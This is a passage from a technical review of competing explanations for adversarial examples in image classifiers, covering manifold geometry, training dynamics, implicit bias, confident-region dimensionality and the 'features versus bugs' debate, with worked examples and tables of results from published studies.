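| Dataset | Dimensions of image / manifold | L2 distance, unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a random subspace |
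|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 / 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Forbidding off-manifold steps made the attack about four to six times as long, while forbidding on-manifold steps barely lengthened it. The on-manifold changes to digits and CIFAR-10 images were also meaningful to a person; one turned a plane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings.

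The last column weakens this evidence. By Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) formula, an attacker confined to 128 random dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would need a change about √(3,072/128) = 4.9 times as long as the margin. Most of the on-manifold attack's difficulty therefore comes from having so few directions available, and would occur even if the boundary were unrelated to the manifold. The on-manifold attack was harder than this comparison predicts only on CIFAR-10. In a separate measurement, Shamir and colleagues likewise found that adversarial changes were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors were on CIFAR-10, but not on the other two datasets.

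The experiments show that ordinary training doesn't remove the network's sensitivity to off-manifold directions, but they don't show that training aligns the boundary with the manifold.

The autoencoders also approximate the manifold only roughly. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a successful attack, so the directions may be wrong at the scale of an attack. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports the opposite pattern with other approximations of the manifold, with on-manifold attacks succeeding more often than off-manifold ones.

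Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, which forces the boundary into sharper turns. But Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary than their ordinary one. They measured curvature where the boundary is nearest the data, though, and the sharp turns could be farther away, on the sides of the dimples.

### Directions that training never changes

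Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi later proved a related result for a completely flat manifold in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. The vulnerability in this case has a simpler cause than the boundary clinging to the data.

Each unit in the first layer computes w·x, where w is its list of weights and x is the image. We can split w into a part in the data's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w·x for any training image. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w only by adding multiples of training images, so the perpendicular part keeps the random values it had before training.

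These leftover weights have no effect on natural data, but they change the score when an attacker moves an input off the subspace. With enough unused dimensions, there is a direction in which a small step changes the answer. Smaller initial weights reduce the problem. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, also reduces it because nothing in the data makes the perpendicular part grow back.

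*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) gives a similar theorem relating the length of the attack to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space. A larger gap makes two-layer networks more vulnerable to attacks that leave the data manifold, without affecting their accuracy on natural data.

If unused dimensions were the whole problem, removing them should make networks robust. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods have not made networks robust in practice. PCA is a crude test of this, since it removes only directions that are unused across the whole dataset, while a curved manifold has different off-manifold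 directions at each point. But real images also vary slightly in nearly every direction, so training does change the weights for even the least-used directions, though slowly.

### Training that stops too soon

That slowness is the basis of Haldar and colleagues' own explanation, which they published in revised form in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. They suppose that some low-variance directions carry information the classifier needs. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier needs a second feature, the presence of a beak.

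A small example shows why learning the second feature slowly would leave a boundary close to the data. Suppose the first coordinate runs from −0.5 upwards for class A and from 0.5 downwards for class B, so the classes overlap on it. The second coordinate is always 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. A linear classifier has weight 1 on the first coordinate and w on the second, and its boundary passes through the origin. The classifier gets every point right once w exceeds 5. The smallest margin is only 0.016 at w = 6, but it rises to 0.075 at w = 20 and 0.095 at w = 100, approaching the maximum of 0.1. Training accuracy is perfect at all three values of w, so it can't be used to tell that training should continue.

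Gradient descent is slow to increase w because it uses the same step size in every direction. The direction in which the loss curves most sharply sets the limit, since larger steps would overshoot there. In logistic regression, the curvature is roughly proportional to the variance of the data. Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to bring the off-manifold weights within a distance δ of their best values is on the order of

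(σ_on / σ_off)² × log(initial distance / δ)

where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations of the on- and off-manifold features. The on-manifold weights need only the logarithm. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, the off-manifold weights take about 10,000 times as many steps. The theorem covers logistic regression and two-layer networks without nonlinear units.

Two obvious remedies are to train for longer and to use a second-order method, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flatter. Haldar and colleagues tried both on small convolutional networks, using only unaltered images. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but they continued to 1,000 epochs for digits and clothing images and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. Measured robustness kept rising, and it rose faster with an approximate second-order method. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, networks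 trained with that method reached about 80% robust accuracy on digits and 40% on clothing. On CIFAR-10, training for 4,000 epochs with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. For comparison, Haldar and colleagues cite 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training.

These would be remarkable results, but the attacks may have been too weak. At 8/255, the attack took four gradient steps from a single starting point. Training for thousands of epochs after the loss has almost vanished also makes a network extremely confident. Its loss then becomes so flat around an image that computer arithmetic can round the gradient to zero. This effect, called gradient masking, gives a gradient attack no direction to follow even if the boundary is close. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that appeared to resist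 standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy left against attacks designed for them. Haldar and colleagues report no attacks that work without gradients, so their numbers are upper bounds and could be far too high.

Longer training did not improve networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales their internal signals during training. Citing earlier theoretical work, Haldar and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation steering training towards a boundary about equally far from all the training points, instead of one as far as possible from the nearest. Gradient masking could also explain the difference if batch normalisation slows the growth of the network's confidence.

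Another experiment seems to contradict the idea that faster learning in weak directions helps. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared stochastic gradient descent with Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets. Stochastic gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, while Adam and RMSProp take relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. The networks had similar accuracy on clean data, but those trained with stochastic gradient descent were clearly more robust to random noise and to adversarial changes in both the L2 and L∞ norms.

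Ma and colleagues explain this with patterns that don't help classification. They found that removing certain frequencies, mostly fine detail, from natural training images caused almost no loss of accuracy. Training does little to control how a network uses such frequencies, and networks trained with the adaptive methods were more sensitive to them. Both explanations could be right about different directions, because faster learning helps if a weak direction carries information about the class, as the beak does, and hurts if it carries only noise.

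### A preference for small weights

Haldar and colleagues assume that training would end at a robust boundary if it ran for long enough. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent keeps raising its scores, and the weights drift towards a combination that gives high scores relative to their total size. For a linear classifier, the combination with the highest scores relative to its size also has the largest L2 margin, but this isn't always true for a network with a hidden layer.

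Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training some two-layer ReLU networks leads to a network that small changes to the input can fool, even though a robust network exists that fits the same data. Their result applies when the training points are nearly perpendicular to one another and gradient descent is taken in the limit of tiny steps. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, by Spencer Frei and co-authors, extends this to data that form clusters, where the trained network classifies new data well and is still not robust.

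A simplified case shows how training can leave the boundary close to the data. There are m training images, half in each class, all perpendicular to one another and all of length √d. The first network has two hidden units. The weights of one are the sum of all class A images divided by d, and those of the other are the same sum for class B. The score is the first unit's output minus the second's, so every class A image scores 1 and every class B image scores −1. An attacker can change a class A image by subtracting a little of every class A image and adding a little of every class B image. Each of these changes lowers the score, and together they bring the image to the boundary at an L2 distance of √(d/m).

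The second network has a separate hidden unit for each training image. Each unit outputs zero unless the input matches its image at least halfway. This network gives the training images the same scores as the first, but no change shorter than √d/2 can flip its classification of any of them.

With d = 3,072 and m = 768, a change of size 2 can fool the first network, while the second resists any change up to about 28. But the sum of the squared weights is at least 39 times as large in the second network, even when both networks are scaled to minimize that sum and the thresholds are left out. Training that favors small weights will therefore produce the first network. The same change fools this network on every training image in class A, much like the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in deep networks.

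Haldar and colleagues reply that the attacks in Frei and co-authors' theorem are about as large as the differences between the classes, so people would notice them. The simplified case suggests that this depends on the number of groups in the data. With only two images, the first network fails at √(d/2), which is half the distance between them, and no boundary could do better. With hundreds, the attack is small compared with the images. A more serious limitation is that photographs share a lot of structure and are far from perpendicular. Nobody has proved the same result for deep networks trained on photographs.

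### Where the predictions conflict

The linearity explanation is compatible with all the others because it concerns how small changes add up, not where the weights come from. The other explanations predict different results for two experiments that anyone can run on an ordinary network.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Longer training on unaltered images | Removing off-manifold directions |
|---|---|---|---|
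| Boundary tilting | The boundary leans along low-variance directions to fit noise | Harmful if it increases overfitting | Helpful |
| Dimpled manifold | The boundary clings to the manifold and bends around the training images | Little change after the first epochs | Helpful |
| Unchanged directions | Random initial weights survive where there are no data | No effect on those weights | Helpful |
| Unfinished convergence | Weights on useful low-variance features are still too small | Helpful | Harmful if the classes overlap without those features |
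| Preference for small weights | Hidden units combine many training images | No cure, because the end point is itself not robust | No cure, because the attack is a mixture of training images |

Tilting and unfinished convergence are the two explanations that conflict most. Tilting implies that the classifier gives low-variance directions too much weight, while unfinished convergence implies that it gives them too little. Ma and colleagues' results favour tilting for at least some directions. The long training runs favour unfinished convergence only if the resulting classifiers remain robust under stronger attacks.

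The long runs also seem to conflict with Shamir and colleagues' observation that the distance to the boundary stopped changing systematically after a few epochs. Batch normalisation may explain the difference, because Shamir and colleagues used ResNet-50, which includes it, and Haldar and colleagues also saw no improvement in networks with it. An experiment could test both explanations by measuring the distance to the boundary throughout a long run, in networks with and without batch normalisation, using an attack that doesn't depend on the loss gradient.

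## Why is every image close to every class?

An attacker can usually choose which wrong label the network gives. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack began by picking a wrong class. The explanations of training above mostly concern the nearest part of the boundary, so they don't explain why a photograph of a deer should be close to the regions for ships, trucks and every other class.

### What it costs to choose the label

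An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the two on photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes), and AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which varied the number of dimensions from 12,288 to 480,000.

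At each resolution, the researchers took four network designs and prepared each in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the image first. This gave 192 networks. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool it, and recorded the size of change that was enough for 90% of the images. For the targeted attacks, they used the most robust network at each resolution.

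They measured size as the mean squared change per colour value. Taking square roots gives the ratio of the lengths, targeted divided by untargeted:

| Images | Target class | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Seeds | Hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food | Hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
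| Generators | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| Generators | Hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

Requiring a particular label therefore makes the change about one and a half to two times as long on average. The ratio mostly falls as resolution rises, but for the generator images it falls and then rises again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations in very small changes, but the design that was most robust for those images also changed twice between resolutions. The food images give the cleanest comparison because the same adversarially trained design was the most robust at all four resolutions.

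They also prove a theorem that suggests why the extra cost should be modest. It assumes that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the cube of possible inputs, and that the network assigns at least a share V of that cube to every class. The length that guarantees a targeted attack then exceeds the length that guarantees an untargeted one by about

√(ln(1/V) / π)

This is 0.86 if V is a tenth and only 2.7 if V is one ten-billionth, whatever the number of dimensions. But the same study found that real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For the food images, the extra length rose from about 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.3 at 400, and the gap narrowed only when measured per colour value.

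The same caution applies to the study's other main finding, that attacks get easier as resolution rises. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the change per colour value in untargeted attacks shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, making it harder to see. But on the food images, the total L2 length of the change grew from 2.0 to 5.2, because there were 39 times as many values to change.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle whether every image is close to every class because of the architecture of deep networks, or because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces combined with how images are distributed in them. Higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily bring images closer to other classes. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits in their linear experiment, the change per pixel needed to cross the boundary stayed the same. But the off-manifold theorem of Haldar and colleagues predicts that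 higher resolution does have this effect when the extra pixels add little useful detail.

### The region a network is confident about

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli argue that every image is close to every class because of the trained network, not the number of pixels. For each class, they consider the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, which they call a perceptual manifold. "Confident region" is a safer name, because "manifold" suggests a thin sheet and the set is solid. They hypothesize that this region extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image.

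Each sample of the region starts as random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The image is then changed step by step to raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%. The experiment repeats this up to a million times and measures how many directions the resulting cloud of images spreads in.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the cloud along the perpendicular directions that PCA finds:

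participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If a cloud in three dimensions has variances 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances 4, 4 and 0, it is 64/32 = 2. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 also give 36/18 = 2, although that cloud extends in all three directions. The ratio weights each direction by its share of the variance, so it can be far below the number of directions in which a set extends.

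The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found similar results for CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches text. Its region for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

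They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust. The squared L2 distance from random noise to the region rose from nearly zero to about 600 as the dimension fell. They plot both correlations but give no coefficients.

The sampled images changed too. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and their samples were recognisable as those animals.

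### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues support the hypothesis with a toy model. The confident region is a filled ellipsoid that extends in k of the d input dimensions and has no thickness in the rest. Its centre and the attacked image are both random points in the cube. Along any direction, the difference between two such points has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the d − k directions where the ellipsoid is flat, the attacker has to cover the whole difference. In the other k directions the difference has a length of about √(k/6), and the ellipsoid already covers part of it. This gives

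expected squared distance ≈ (d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. They drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 3,072, the formula predicts:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid, k | R | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.3 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 1,536 | 19.3 | 256 | 16.0 |
| 3,060 | 19.3 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 | 3.3 |
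| 3,072 | 1 | 468 | 21.6 |

The formula gives a squared distance of 11 at full dimension, but Salvatore and colleagues quote about 50. The formula is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which leaves out points that stick out beyond the ellipsoid's short axes. An exact calculation for the ellipsoid gives a squared distance of about 52, or a distance of about 7.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the argument. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions but is still almost as far from a random image as a single point would be. A region with many dimensions is close to a random image only if it is also large.

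The toy model also predicts distances far longer than those of real attacks. Even a single missing dimension adds 1/6 to the squared distance, which gives a length of 0.41. In Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the boundary was within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images. The model still makes it plausible that a region with many dimensions is closer than another random picture.

### What the dimension measures

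The choice of starting point affects the measured dimension. A million images of pure noise, never shown to a network, would have a participation ratio of about d/(1 + d/1,000,000), slightly below the input dimension d because of sampling error. That is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values for the standard networks. The search must have moved the noise images so little that their distribution kept its original shape.

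This is good evidence that noise lies close to every class, but weaker evidence that dimension explains the closeness, because both measurements come from the same search. If a class's region is near the starting noise, the samples stay noise-like and the dimension comes out high. If the region is far away, the search has to overwrite the noise with patterns the network associates with the class, and the dimension can fall. An appendix reports similar but slightly shorter distances for the truck class when the search starts from photographs, but the dimension estimates still start from noise.

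An older method avoids this problem. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of another class and searched for the target class by changing the image only within a random subspace. They increased the number of dimensions until the search could typically reach 50% confidence in the target class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for any of the ten classes. Two flat subspaces generally meet when their dimensions add up to at least 3,072, so Fort and colleagues concluded that each class region has an effective dimension above 3,000.

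But this method doesn't limit how far the search can go. With a linear classifier for two classes, almost any line through an image eventually crosses the boundary, so the method would give each region a dimension of about 3,071 however large the margin was. The networks in that study also showed the opposite correlation, since those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. Fort and colleagues did not test these networks against adversarial attacks, so both results can hold, but the link between dimension and robustness isn't general.

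The two papers' figures differ even for photographs. The older paper reports a participation ratio of 260 for a natural CIFAR-10 class, and the newer one reports 10. The older figure can't be right under the definition above, because the same paper reports that 98 directions carry 90% of the variance, which caps the ratio at about 121.

### The 90% threshold

Robust networks are generally less confident than standard ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found lower confidence even on unaltered images. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of robust networks at 60–70% on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. A 90% confidence threshold therefore includes most photographs for a standard network but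 excludes most for a robust one.

A network's confidence can change without its decision boundary changing. In a network with two classes, 90% confidence requires one score to exceed the other by about 2.2. Halving both scores for every input changes no labels, so robust accuracy stays the same and the network is exactly as easy to fool. But the original scores must now differ by about 4.4 to reach 90% confidence, so the confident region shrinks.

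The low dimensions also depend on the confidence threshold. If every input belonged to its highest-scoring class, the ten regions would fill the whole cube, and at least one would take up a tenth of it or more. A set that large has a participation ratio close to 3,072, however robust the network is. So all ten regions can be low-dimensional only if, for most inputs in the cube, the network gives no class 90% confidence.

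None of the appendices varies the threshold for a given network. The ImageNet experiments use 80%, which is still above the usual confidence of robust networks. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at that network's typical confidence on photographs.

### People accept more than photographs

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. It compares every input the network accepts with a natural set that contains only photographs somebody took. But people also accept photographs with a little noise. Since the noise can point in any direction, the set of images a person would call a cat has some thickness in all 3,072 dimensions, as the network's region does.

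Slight noise hardly affects the participation ratio, though. If natural colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a ratio of 10, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13. Other images that people accept would raise it much more. For example, shrinking each photograph to the middle quarter of the frame and filling the rest with random noise gives a ratio of about 230, close to that of the most robust networks. Many of the objects would still be recognisable, at least at higher resolutions. The appendices include no tests of noisy or otherwise altered photographs. The gap between people and standard networks is probably real, but comparing 3,060 with 10 exaggerates it.

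Human categories are also closer together than natural images suggest. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an adversarially trained network to design targeted changes to images with 150,528 colour values. They showed people each changed image for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it was. At an L2 budget of 30, an average of about 20 eight-bit steps per value, people chose the category the researchers had targeted 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes designed with an ordinary network had no such effect.

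So changes of length 30 can also lead people to see an arbitrary photograph as many different categories, but that length is about 200 times the average change that fooled Shamir and colleagues' ImageNet network.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The 18 networks differ in training method, architecture and training data, any of which could affect both dimension and robustness. Adversarial training might push class regions away from ordinary images and lower the dimension only as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues describe dimensional alignment with people as a likely prerequisite for robustness, but they don't deliberately change the dimension in either the main experiments or the appendices.

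Halving the scores shrinks the confident region but leaves robust accuracy unchanged, so shrinking the region is not enough to make a network robust. Testing whether a lower dimension helps when the boundary also moves would require training networks to have lower-dimensional confident regions without showing them adversarial examples, holding their confidence on photographs fixed, and then attacking them.

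## Is the data to blame rather than the boundary?

According to most of the explanations so far, a network is sensitive to tiny changes by accident, because its boundary depends on noise or on directions that training never affected. The main rival view is that these changes alter real patterns, which networks use because they help to classify new photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues for this view and tests it with altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set.

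### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image. A non-robust feature predicts the label on natural images, but a change within the budget can reverse its prediction.

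Such a feature can be invisible and still reliable. Suppose that in images of one class a fixed pattern raises half of the 3,072 colour values by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, the other class has the opposite pattern, and everything else is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Nobody could see the pattern, but a linear classifier that adds the values raised in the first class and subtracts the rest is right 98.7% of the time, because its score averages +30.7 for one class and −30.7 for the other, with a standard deviation of 13.9. An attacker who changes each value by 0.02, about five 8-bit steps, can replace the pattern with its opposite and reduce accuracy to 1.3%. No classifier is more accurate on these data, so more examples or longer training would not remove the weakness.

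### Training without the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They assumed that an adversarially trained network relied mainly on robust features, and used one to build a replacement for every training image. For each image, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced activations similar to the original's in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the result the original's label. The random image's other features have no connection with that label, so learning them should not help a new network predict it.

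They then trained a new network on the replacements without adversarial examples. As a control, they built another set of replacements using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. All accuracies below are for normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
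| Ordinary, replacements from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, replacements from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data therefore moved the boundary away from many of the images. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not undo the gain. Networks of other designs gave the same result, so the replacements don't simply encode the first network's weights.

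The gain is much smaller at larger budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They argue that the replacements still contain fragile patterns. A network can compute a robust feature by combining many non-robust ones, and ordinary training doesn't force the new network to compute it in a way that resists attack.

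### Learning from wrong labels

If an attack only exploited the faults of one network, another network trained on the altered images would learn nothing about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. For each training image, they chose a target class and found a change, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They labeled the altered image with the target class. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

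In one version they chose the target label at random, so what a person sees in the picture hardly helps to predict it. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". In this second version, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly but gives the wrong answer on the test set. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

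| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the next-class version for CIFAR-10, the new network put 43.7% of test photographs in their true class and 16.2% in the next class. Guessing would put about 10% in each. The network had learned more from changes too small to see than from the visible animals and vehicles. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the changes, the result reversed, with 5.8% in the true class and 65.5% in the next.

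This could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned more from the next-class images were easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

### Replies and counterexamples

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), showed a flaw in the random-label version. A small change towards "frog" can make an image slightly more frog-like in ways a robust classifier would detect, and because the labels are otherwise random, even this faint signal helps predict them. Goh trained on those images using only ten provably robust linear features and reached 23.5% accuracy. Goh compares this with 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure; the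 CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. On the next-class version the same features gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the result there does not depend on such leakage.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents an attack whose adversarial examples carry no useful features. The attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, still classify it correctly. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The new network put 75.9% of test photographs in the next class and only 2.5% in their true class, because it had learned from the visible content of the training images and not from the adversarial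 changes.

Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a deep network had fit 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify nearly every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This is the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, but in a deep network.

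Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They deny having claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They argue that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because ordinary attacks also reverse features that help models classify natural images. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, and that models trained on them do not learn to classify natural images, which fits their explanation of transfer.

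They also argue that networks can rely more on fragile patterns than on visible ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% above. Nakkiran's run of the standard experiment suggests that this depends on the attack. With L2 changes, the new network predicted the true class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3%. With L∞ changes, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how far the attack moved the average output of four other networks of the same design. An example counts here as a bug if that output moved less than a tenth as far as it does between natural images of the two classes. Bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at an L∞ budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

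These shares don't show which kind lies at the nearest point of the boundary. When an image is already close to one network's boundary, a slight change to a shared feature can push it across while hardly affecting the other four networks, which counts as a bug under this measure. At larger budgets, the attack continues after crossing the boundary, so it may alter shared features unnecessarily.

A better test is to repair the bugs and see what remains. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Bugs fell from 64% to 28% of successful attacks at 1/255, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L2 length of the change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. At 5/255, robust accuracy was still 0.7%.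 This supports the claim that repairing bugs is not enough.

### Useful directions with little variance

Ilyas and colleagues did not have to say what the fragile patterns look like, and their definition allows almost any function. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) consider this definition too general to reveal much about a dataset. They looked instead for directions along which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary but which still help to classify them. They used PCA to sort the 3,072 perpendicular directions by variance, kept only some of them, converted the results back into images and trained networks on those images.

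| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, standard network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| 513–3,072 | about 2% | about 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | about 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | about 74% | 86% |

Most of the variation between photographs thus helps little in classifying them. A standard network can fit the training images using only the first 16 components, but what it learns does not carry over to new images, while what it learns from the components with almost no variance does. This is good evidence for the premise behind Haldar and colleagues' example of the bird's beak, that low-variance directions can hold information a classifier needs.

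Prach and Lampert's robust networks are built so that their output never changes by more than the input does, which guarantees a lower bound on robust accuracy. At an L2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), one such network reached only 35% on the last combination in the table, while another of their networks reached 62% on complete images. Removing components 17 to 512, which hold about 26% of the variance, therefore hurts a robust network badly but a standard one only a little.

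Low variance alone doesn't explain all of this. If colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image lies about 13.9 from the average image, and the part of that difference in the last 1,024 components has a length of about 0.2. In those components, two images are about 0.28 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.14 can move one halfway to the other, and robust classification from those components alone is hopeless. But the part in components 513 to 3,072 has a length of about 2, or 14 times the budget. If robust networks can't use those directions, it must be because classes differ much less there than individual images do.

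### Is the tilt useful or accidental?

These findings are compatible with a tilted boundary, because a classifier that relies on a low-variance direction has a boundary that leans along that direction. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the changes an attacker makes can teach a network to classify new images, which would not be possible if those changes only reflected noise that the classifier had fitted.

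Changing the earlier example of a leaning boundary shows the difference. The two classes are again normally distributed, with centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.05 vertically. The vertical coordinate now helps tell the classes apart. The most accurate linear classifier for such data weights each coordinate by its class average divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, so its boundary leans by almost 89°.

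| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ignores the vertical coordinate | 84.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% |
| Tilted, most accurate on clean data | 98.7% | 67.2% | 9.0% |

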